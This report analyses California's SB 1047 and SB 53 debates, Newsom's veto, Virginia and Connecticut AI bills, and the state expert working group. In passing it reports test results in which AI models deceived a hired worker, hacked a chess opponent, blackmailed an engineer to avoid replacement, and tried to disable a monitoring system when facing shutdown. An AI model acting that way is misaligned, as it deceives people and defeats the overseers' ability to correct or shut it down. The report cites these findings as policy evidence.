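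Irwin also asked what safety testing involved. Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, said that testing for the abilities the bill described took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. This testimony about the cost of precautions was probably the most concrete of the day, and no one estimated how likely a catastrophe was.

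Supporters, including Wiener, Kagan, Revanur and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, pointed out that large AI companies had already promised to do safety testing or were already doing it. Several had signed commitments in Seoul the month before. A legislator who was unsure about catastrophic risk could still think that companies should keep their word. Wiener said a law was needed anyway because the companies might have different leaders or face stronger pressure for profit in a few years.

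Bauer-Kahan said that nobody had objected to her directly about the definition of critical harm, and that there seemed to be consensus that "these are things we don't want to happen". That consensus did not extend to whether an AI model would cause mass casualties, which the Chamber of Progress had doubted in April. In June its lobbyist stated only the group's position, and the staff quoted what its letter said about competition.

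### The 2025 background paper

In May 2025, after Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and while SB 53 was moving through the legislature, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee held an informational hearing on automated decision systems and frontier models. The background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of automated decisions with the risks of frontier models, which it describes as "speculative and remote" for the moment. It adds that the consequences of frontier risks could be catastrophic or even existential.

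For automated decisions, the staff cited a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania that disproportionately targeted poor families, and health software that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. For frontier models, however, they cited mostly experiments. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialized training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

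Neither experiment applies well to the frontier-model bills. The drug-design system was a specialized tool, unlike the huge general-purpose models the bills covered. The staff's account of the MIT exercise doesn't compare the students with others who had only a search engine, so it can't show how much the chatbots added.

The evidence on loss of control also came from tests. GPT-4 had claimed to be a person with impaired vision to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. Other models had cheated at chess by hacking their opponent. The staff noted that these behaviors had occurred in research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk. They borrowed the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, to describe the problem that acting early may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave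 society unprepared.

ACR 215 also appears here, in the part on automated decisions. The Asilomar principles are broad enough to support almost any AI bill. The staff cited them for human values, privacy and liberty, and left out the line on catastrophic risk that Senate staff had emphasized a year earlier.

### The SB 53 analyses

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's July analysis of the bill, opens with the prospect of a frontier model helping to cure a disease or design the next pandemic. The staff described the bill as "light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to keep the largest developers safe and accountable. Wiener's statement cited the recent report by the governor's expert working group and repeated its list of severe harms: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

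By September, Wiener had narrowed the bill further, and the committee heard it again. The new analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), changed "light-touch" to "very light-touch". In his statement, Wiener described the bill's duties and said that safety "does not stifle success", but he no longer listed particular harms.

Both analyses still mentioned extinction, but far from the first page. The staff reused the risk section of their May paper, which describes laboratory tests and then covers the Center for AI Safety's statement in one sentence. The section doesn't quote the pause letter.

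| Staff document | How it introduces the danger | Wiener's statement | Where extinction appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee, April 2024 | "Catastrophic possibilities" that experts have warned of | Benefits, past lessons, guardrails | In the discussion of existential risk and the reply to an opponent |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, June 2024 | Employees' warning of extinction | Same as in April | In the opening, the staff's summary and the discussion of existential risk |
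| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, May 2025 | "Speculative and remote", possibly existential | None, as there was no bill | In one sentence after the laboratory tests |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, July 2025 | A designed pandemic, disrupted infrastructure | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | In one sentence after the laboratory tests |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, September 2025 | Catastrophic harms that experts have warned of | Leadership in innovation, the bill's duties | In one sentence after the laboratory tests |

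After the veto, committee staff changed their arguments more than supporters did. In 2024 the staff relied mainly on the authority of worried experts, while in 2025 they described tests and acknowledged how limited the evidence was. Supporters did not simply replace extinction with named harms. Wiener had already named weapons and large-scale damage in June 2024, though his July 2025 written statement was more specific about the dangers than the previous year's.

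The veto is one likely cause, since Newsom had asked for regulation based on evidence and the staff quoted him at length. But the staff also had more evidence to describe. Their July analysis added a test that Anthropic had published that spring, in which its Claude model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The staff wrote in July that the model "blackmailed the engineer", but in September they wrote that it "indicated an intent to blackmail", evidently still checking how strongly they could describe the result.

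### "Destroy the human race"

Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair and a skeptic, asked the most direct question about extinction at the hearing on September 11, 2025. She asked Wiener for the worst scenario he had in mind and what could "destroy the human race". CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) has the full exchange.

Wiener began with nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, then mentioned models that could make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. He went on to chatbots that had tried to get children to kill themselves, which he called catastrophic for the family. He conceded that such a case might not fall within the bill's definitions, and it almost certainly would not, because a single suicide falls far short of the bill's minimum scale of harm. He finished with very large-scale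 cybercrime.

Most of these disasters would be terrible but would not come close to ending humanity, so Wiener had answered a somewhat easier question than the one Dixon asked. Neither he nor anyone else at the hearing raised loss of control, although the bill covered it and the staff had linked it to the extinction statement. Wiener may have thought the committee would more readily take power failures and weapons seriously, but nothing in the transcript confirms this.

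Dixon agreed that the examples were "horrific events" and asked whether criminals would obey the law. Wiener said developers could design models to be harder to misuse, and that the bill covered the large companies that built them. Bauer-Kahan later added that whistleblower protections would help because a worried employee might report people with bad intentions, who would not report themselves.

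Supporters otherwise talked about transparency and past mistakes. Adam Billen of Encode, formerly Encode Justice, said AI seemed to be following the path of unregulated social media. He argued that SB 53 would hold companies to the safety promises they had already made, much as his group and others had argued in 2024. Wiener addressed members' worries about innovation, saying that if something went badly wrong without rules, the public reaction might stifle the industry far more than the bill would.

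In brief remarks, CalChamber's representative thanked Wiener for his changes, said her organization still opposed the bill unless he amended it further, and referred members to its letter. Three other trade groups took the same position. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

### CalCompute

Both bills also included CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that would give startups, researchers and community groups access to the processing power needed for large AI models. Supporters could therefore offer legislators a benefit other than protection from disaster.

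The argument for CalCompute was about concentrated economic power. In April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff cited a *Washington Post* report that Meta planned to acquire 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Economic Security California Action wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, which put small firms at a disadvantage. The Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute but opposed the rest of the bill.

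CalCompute remained prominent in 2025. In July it came first in the official subject line of SB 53, "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". At the September hearing, one of the two supporting witnesses, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, used her time to speak about CalCompute. She told members that New York's public cluster, Empire AI, already had more than 200 researchers working on projects such as cancer diagnostics. Bauer-Kahan called CalCompute the one part of Wiener's work that everyone should agree on, and said competition was among the best ways to counter AI's risks to equity.

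CalCompute is only loosely connected with catastrophic risk. Supporters said the cluster would aid research on safe deployment, and Bauer-Kahan said in 2024 that it would "create safety amongst all players". But a cluster that helps more people build large models could also spread dangerous abilities, and no witness at either hearing discussed that. CalCompute probably mattered more to the coalition, because it gave legislators and groups concerned with inequality or monopoly their own reason to support a frontier-model bill.

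Supporting CalCompute also committed the state to little spending. According to the September 2025 analysis, SB 53 would set up a consortium to design CalCompute and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature provided the money.

### Public reasons and private motives

Hearings and committee analyses are good evidence of which reasons people were willing to give in public. They show that Wiener kept describing his bills as modest and that most business groups argued that the bills were unworkable rather than deny the danger. They are much weaker evidence of why anyone held a position, because sponsors pick their witnesses, witnesses with two minutes to speak make only their most useful arguments, and members often decide how to vote before the hearing starts.

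Votes are also hard to interpret. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) records that three Republicans, Joe Patterson, Josh Hoover and Dixon, did not vote on SB 1047. They did not necessarily reject the catastrophic-risk argument, since they also did not vote that day on SB 942, a bill about identifying AI-generated content. Patterson had complained at the hearing that he'd had too little time to study the amendments, and told Wiener, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy."

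Wiener was inconsistent about interpreting other people's motives. In 2024 he told the committee that the opposition's fundamental objection was to liability, whatever its other complaints. In September 2025 Dixon asked him why the large platforms were not taking a position on SB 53, noting that he had met with them. Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them." Anthropic had sent a lobbyist to support the bill, and technology trade associations were there to oppose it in its current form. The other large companies may have stayed silent because they could accept the bill, or because they preferred to let their associations argue for them.

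## Veto messages and what governors objected to

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, but he agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models to cover, its failure to account for where people used them, and what he saw as a lack of empirical grounding. Around the same time, the governors of Virginia and Connecticut blocked AI bills that dealt mainly with discrimination, partly for the same reasons. This overlap makes the veto weaker evidence that Newsom rejected the catastrophic-risk argument.

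### The amendments of summer 2024

Wiener amended SB 1047 more than once as it moved through the Assembly. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that the June amendments limited the bill to very large models and clarified who was liable for modified versions. They also responded to open-source developers' complaints about the shutdown requirement. These developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

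The larger changes came on August 15. The table draws on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors.

| Subject | Before August 15 | After August 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
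| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for actual harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions and sent to the attorney general |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | No permanent threshold | No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million on it |

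"Reasonable care" is the usual standard in lawsuits over accidents, and a developer meets it by doing what a sensible person would have done in its place. Most of the amendments weakened the bill, but others added penalties for auditors who knowingly misreported their findings and a requirement to publish safety protocols.

Anthropic had some influence on these changes. In July it had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than enforce rules before any harm occurred. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm and worried that the rules for auditors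 were ambiguous.

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called the amendments "more about optics than substance" and said they did little for universities and open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9.

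### The case for and against SB 1047

In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models were a matter for the federal government, because federal agencies had the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It thought states could deal with biased hiring and deepfakes, which most legislatures were already doing. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision" of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the rules but said little about what the rules would require of developers.

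Meta, which releases its Llama models for anyone to download, was mainly worried about open-source development. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, explained the problem in an August 7 letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers would stop releasing their models if the state held them liable for what others did with them, which would hurt the small companies that relied on those models. She also thought nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. She overstated this second point, at least for downloaded models, because the shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer controlled.

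After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, acknowledged "great improvements" but still opposed SB 1047 (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They argued that someone could release an open model in another state and Californians would download it. They wanted the government to instead control the physical tools needed to make weapons. But the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, so their objection holds only for developers with no business there.

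The bill's best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had also signed the extinction statement that committee staff quoted. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which they wrote with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the bill the "bare minimum". The bill had no licensing system, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them automatically liable for a catastrophe.

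Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues answered that, if so, companies should not mind being responsible for preventing them. That does not quite follow, because a company would have to pay for tests and audits even if the danger were imaginary. Their argument about startups was stronger, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

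Anthropic gave a more specific timeline than most others in the debate over the bill. It told Newsom that its work with experts on biological defense and cybersecurity pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. The forecast looks reasonable in hindsight for cyberattacks, since the company restricted its Mythos model over its cyberattack abilities 20 months later.

### What Newsom accepted

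In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted more of the sponsors' case than many opponents had. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Some of this agreement was conventional. In another veto that year, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), Newsom said he shared the bill author's desire to speed up the move to zero-emission vehicles, but rejected the bill because of a budget shortfall. He went further in the SB 1047 message, telling those who saw "no problem here to solve" that they were wrong and promising to work on new legislation, a promise Wiener could hold him to.

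Newsom concentrated on three objections. He did not mention open-source models, the shutdown requirement, audits or developers' liability, which companies and members of Congress had complained about most.

### Size and cost

Newsom's first objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the law could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

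Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous, as the drug-design system that researchers turned toward chemical weapons in 2022 suggests. But SB 1047 used both a size threshold and an evaluation of a system's "actual risks", which he presented as alternatives. The threshold determined which developers had to test their models for dangerous abilities, and the tests were meant to find out whether a particular model had them. Without a threshold, the state would need another way to decide which developers had to test, or have to require tests from all of them.

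Requiring tests from everyone would have burdened startups, which Bengio and colleagues said the $100 million figure would spare. The amended bill also let the Government Operations Agency revise the computing threshold as the technology changed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had favored the bill, did not believe Newsom would have signed a version that also covered smaller models. Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers, and a broader bill would have made that worse.

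The threshold alone probably did not decide the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The New York and Connecticut laws use the same threshold, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Newsom may have changed his mind, or he may have found a crude threshold more acceptable in a law with lighter duties, where a mistake about which models to cover would do less harm.

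### Where people use a system

Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

These criteria suit a law on discrimination such as Colorado's, but they fit catastrophic misuse poorly. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home, and the request need not involve sensitive data or an official decision.

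Mowshowitz adds that the bill did not regulate functions. It required developers to take precautions with the model as a whole, and nobody had to seek approval for each use. Newsom's complaint still has some merit, because any delay or cost in releasing a model would also affect its harmless uses.

A coalition of industry groups and think tanks made a stronger version of the argument. The coalition objected in its letter to Newsom, published by NetChoice (2024), that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". Many tools can do harm, and the law usually punishes the person who misuses them. Mowshowitz answers that punishment comes too late for a catastrophe, and that once a dangerous model is available for download, neither the state nor the developer has much control over who uses it. That answer is persuasive for weapons and for loss of control, where there may be no human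 culprit to punish. It is less persuasive for fraud, because the state can wait to punish fraud until it happens without risking mass casualties.

Regulating uses can also burden far more businesses. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, another writer on AI policy, who pointed to a California rule that made companies seeking state contracts document all their uses of generative AI. Ball feared that such paperwork would spread to the rest of the economy.

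### Empirical evidence

In his third objection, Newsom came closest to addressing the catastrophic-risk argument. He wrote that California should not settle for a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means measuring how quickly models are gaining particular abilities and estimating what they may soon be able to do.

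Lofgren had made a similar complaint in August. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also pointed out that no standard tests existed for whether a model could cause a critical harm, although developers' liability would depend on such judgments.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to write it. But a bill that experts helped to write can still rest mainly on their forecasts. Bengio and colleagues had been more careful. They conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but insisted that the risks were probable enough to justify precautions.

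Newsom could consistently refuse to wait for a disaster and still want evidence about what models can do, because researchers can measure a model's abilities before anyone misuses it. But developers hold much of this evidence. SB 1047 would have required them to test their models and publish their safety protocols, so the veto left the state with less of the information Newsom wanted than the bill would have provided.

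Wiener also mocked the message for objecting that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both can be true if a bill covers too few models and demands too much of those it covers. But someone with those complaints would normally ask for a bill that covers more models and demands less of each, and Newsom did not clearly describe one.

### Virginia and Connecticut

In Virginia, Delegate Michelle Maldonado's HB 2094 would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state Senate passed it 21 to 19, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025, even though observers thought it friendlier to business than Colorado's act, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The House let the veto stand on April 2, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's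 *HB2094* (2025).

Youngkin's message, *Governor's Veto* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2025), is mostly about economic growth. He cited his administration's goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups and wrote that the bill would drive away jobs and investment. He considered the bill's "rigid framework" unsuited to a fast-moving industry and especially hard on small firms without compliance departments. He added that existing laws covered discrimination, privacy and libel.

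In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney's SB 2 would have required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 in April 2024, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) reports that Microsoft and IBM supported it, while the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, opposed it.

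Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened to veto the bill. *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that he did not want Connecticut to act first or the 50 states to regulate AI separately, and that he worried AI startups would choose Georgia or Texas instead. The House never voted on the bill.

Maroney tried again in 2025. He removed the reference to algorithmic discrimination to win Republican votes, and the Senate passed the new version 32 to 4. Senator Gary Winfield, who voted for it, said the deletion left a "glaring hole". Lamont still objected to "a patchwork quilt of regulations", CT Mirror reported, and another veto threat stopped the bill. Maroney told Pluribus News that he was disappointed not to have built a bigger coalition for the parts he had given up.

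Lamont never had to write a veto message for SB 2, so his column in the table is based on what he and his office told reporters.

| Objection | Newsom on SB 1047 | Youngkin on HB 2094 | Lamont on SB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would hold back innovation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The technology is changing too fast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It would burden or drive away startups | No | Yes | Yes |
| Existing laws already cover the harm | No | Yes | No |
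| A state should not act alone | Rejected this | No | Yes |
| Size is a poor measure of risk | Yes | No | No |
| There is too little evidence | Yes | No | No |

All three governors worried about innovation and the speed of change, although only the bill before Newsom was about catastrophes. Some organizations had lobbied more than one of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047 premature and warned Newsom that it would stifle AI (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Six months later the Chamber also asked Youngkin to veto HB 2094, arguing that nobody had properly studied the effects on small businesses (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, signed the coalition letter against SB 1047 and called HB 2094 "heavy-handed" in a letter to Youngkin.

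A governor who fears losing AI companies can therefore oppose a bill whatever harm it is meant to prevent. Virginia and Connecticut tried roughly the kind of regulation Newsom seemed to prefer, based on where people use AI and what decisions it affects, and their governors also found it too burdensome.

Newsom did not oppose all AI regulation. He wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, which suggests that he found documented harms more persuasive than predicted ones. He accepted that catastrophe was a reason to legislate but probably doubted that supporters had shown enough to justify the bill he vetoed. Neither of the other two governors demanded evidence as he did, though three governors are a small sample.

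### The lobbying of the governor

Governors also use veto messages to justify their decisions to supporters, companies and voters. A few weeks before the veto, Newsom said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reports that he told the paper his decision on a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He may have been half joking, but the remark was an unusual admission that he had not settled the question on principle.

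Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed it. The Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song against it. More than 125 actors, directors and musicians urged Newsom to sign it. Elon Musk also supported it, though his company xAI would probably have had to comply.

The veto message shares wording and points with these letters. Lofgren had written of the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words. Anthropic had written that strategies for reducing risk were evolving rapidly and that a federal institute would probably produce guidance on national security risks. Newsom made both points in similar language, although Anthropic had presented the federal guidance as something California could use in its own rules. The resemblances suggest that his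 staff had read the letters or talked to people who had, but they don't show which arguments changed his mind.

Mowshowitz thinks the stated reasons were mostly a pretense. He suggests that Newsom worried about the effect on industry, gave in to lobbying, or was protecting his presidential ambitions. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action likewise blamed the power of wealthy technology companies. Both inferred Newsom's motives from the veto and from weaknesses in his message. Heavy lobbying makes their explanation plausible, but Newsom also heard from prominent supporters of the bill, and a sincere worry about California's largest industry would have led to the same decision. Mowshowitz reports that Ball believed at least some of the message was genuine.

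Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections while he could still amend the bill. Newsom's spokesperson had told reporters in August that the office did not typically comment on pending legislation, so its silence is not necessarily damning. Perhaps more telling, Newsom chose the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, to help lead the expert group he announced with the veto. Li's AI startup had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

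### What happened to the later bills

Youngkin's departure evidently did not remove the main obstacles to AI legislation in Virginia. In 2026, under his Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, legislators dropped most of that year's AI bills or postponed them to 2027. Cliff Hayes, who chaired the House technology committee, required AI bills to fit the state's privacy law, cost little and avoid conflict with a presidential order that threatened states' broadband funding. Virginia expected almost $1.5 billion of that funding, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature.

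Connecticut's third attempt succeeded. Lamont had his own AI and social media proposals in 2026, and Maroney added parts of them to a new bill, SB 5. The House passed it 131 to 17, CT Mirror reported, and Lamont signed it in May.

SB 5 defines "catastrophic risk" and protects whistleblowers employed by frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Its rules on hiring software require notices to workers and applicants but not audits or risk assessments, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination" as such.

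Lamont twice blocked Maroney's earlier AI bills before signing a law that names catastrophic risk, but nothing suggests that the catastrophic-risk argument persuaded him. He praised the law for protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation. The Connecticut Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), does not mention frontier developers or their employees. Its closest reference to catastrophic risk is a promise to protect residents from "harmful AI models".

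## California's expert working group and the passage of SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts how California should govern frontier AI instead. They published their final report in June 2025, and Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto.

### Members and assignment

Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers of its report. All 23 authors listed a university or Carnegie as their affiliation. The draft's expert reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig,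 who had both urged Newsom to sign SB 1047.

Newsom asked broadly for an approach to the use and governance of generative AI, including guardrails against "material risks". The group took this to mean mainly frontier models, and left out jobs, the environmental effects of data centers and many particular kinds of misuse. Its scope was therefore nearly the reverse of a typical state task force's. The group also declined to argue for or against any bill.

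### Catastrophic risk in the draft and final reports

The group released a draft on March 18, 2025, collected comments, and published the final version on June 17. In the final version, it warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", and said that experts disagree about how likely these are. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, the group wrote that scams, biased systems and privacy violations had already done clear harm, but that the evidence on biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control was growing, though still unclear. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others expected harm on a societal scale within months.

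The group wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft. Some of its examples came after that draft. In April OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Much of this evidence came from the developers, who know their models best but also have reasons to make them sound powerful. The results on loss of control came from artificial tests. In one, OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5 percent of cases after researchers made it appear that the model would be shut down. The group thought none of these tests was likely to show an immediate risk.

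### Trust but verify

The group began with the same "evidence dilemma" that the Assembly committee's staff had described. Because legislators may have to act before there is strong evidence of a catastrophe, the group argued that evidence should include forecasts, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive damage.

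The nuclear weapons example is of limited help because physicists have a well-tested theory of what those weapons do, while the group itself acknowledged that the science of evaluating AI is immature. But the group's wider definition of evidence allowed legislators to count laboratory tests, which partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

The group then argued that developers hold much of this evidence but publish little of it. It cited a 2024 index that scored major developers on transparency. On average, they scored 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects after release.

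From this the group concluded that the law should start by producing evidence, and it discussed several ways to do so:

- Developers would publish information about their safety practices, their security and the tests they run before releasing a model.
- Outside researchers would be able to test models without fear of a ban or a lawsuit. Many companies' terms of service prohibited such research.
- Whistleblower protection might extend to conduct that is dangerous but legal, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.
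- Developers would have to report certain incidents to the government, and users could report them voluntarily. The group suggested starting with a short list of harms and revising it as reports came in.

In the group's slogan, "trust" means relying on the companies' expertise, and "verify" means having someone independent check their claims. The group said explicitly that disclosure alone would not be enough. Legislators could use the resulting evidence to decide whether stricter rules were necessary.

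This argument can appeal to people who disagree about the odds of a catastrophe, because both those who think the risk is tiny and those who think it is large may want to know what the companies have found. Its weakness is that a disclosure law does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The argument also assumes that smaller incidents will give some warning before a very large one.

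### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

The group supported its case with the history of internet security, from which it concluded that safety is easier to build in early. Researchers had warned about poor computer security for years before 1988, when a graduate student released a program that spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of machines on the internet within a day. By the time the internet was a commercial network, its insecure design was very hard to change.

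Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they publicly emphasized doubt. Oil companies modeled global warming fairly accurately decades ago, yet they also told the public that the science was uncertain. The group believed independent assessment could have revealed these risks sooner. It added that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which had called for transparency.

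The group also gave shorter examples of rules that worked, such as those for seat belts, which save lives without making cars less useful. It noted that a person can choose to wear a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

The selection of cases is somewhat one-sided. In the three main cases the warnings proved right, and the group did not give similar attention to a technology whose critics had wrongly predicted disaster. The cases are good evidence that companies sometimes hide what they know and that delay can do harm, but they offer little evidence about whether frontier models will cause a catastrophe.

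### Thresholds

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. The group agreed that any threshold is imperfect but thought that laws need thresholds. It considered basing them on the developer (such as its revenue) or on the model's cost (such as spending on computing), test results, or impact (such as the number of users), and advised legislators to choose whichever fits the law's purpose.

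Before training begins, a company can estimate how much computing it will use, so it can tell early on whether a law based on computing will apply to it. Test results might seem a more obvious basis for a law about dangerous abilities, but a company gets them only after training.

The group concluded that no single measure was adequate and that policymakers should be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. It also cautioned against general measures of company size, because a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model.

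### From the report to SB 53

Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding it to cover transparency. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations and its "trust, but verify" approach.

*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) described that version a day later. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, release a report with each major new model, and tell the attorney general about certain incidents within 15 days. They would also have to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, which no major developer was doing at the time. The bill left out SB 1047's liability for developers. A later version added independent audits, starting in 2030.

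Wiener cut the bill back on September 5, a week before the end of the session. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 changes that its staff said were meant "to address opposition concerns". The table compares some of these changes with the working group's views.

| Subject | Working group | SB 53 before September | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Essential, with legal protection for researchers | Independent audits from 2030 | No audits; developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
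| Models used internally | Oversight should cover them | Developers publish risk assessments | Developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Changing who is covered | Policymakers should be able to change the measure | Attorney general could issue regulations | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Revenue test for large developers | Cautioned against general measures of company size | $100 million | $500 million |
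| Whistleblowers | Covering contractors adds accountability but also cost | Contractors included | Only employees who handle critical safety risks |

The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause harm, and barred local governments from regulating frontier models. Developers that meet the computing threshold but not the revenue test kept only light duties, such as publishing a model's release date and intended uses.

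Losing the audits did the most damage to the working group's plan, because they would have supplied much of the verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state would instead have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. But the audits would not have begun until 2030. The change to internal risk assessments mattered as soon as the law took effect, because the public lost access to information that the state would still receive.

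The bill never included the legal protection for outside researchers that the group had recommended, but most of the group's other recommendations survived in some form. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Singer had helped write the group's report, so he was judging a law based partly on his own work.

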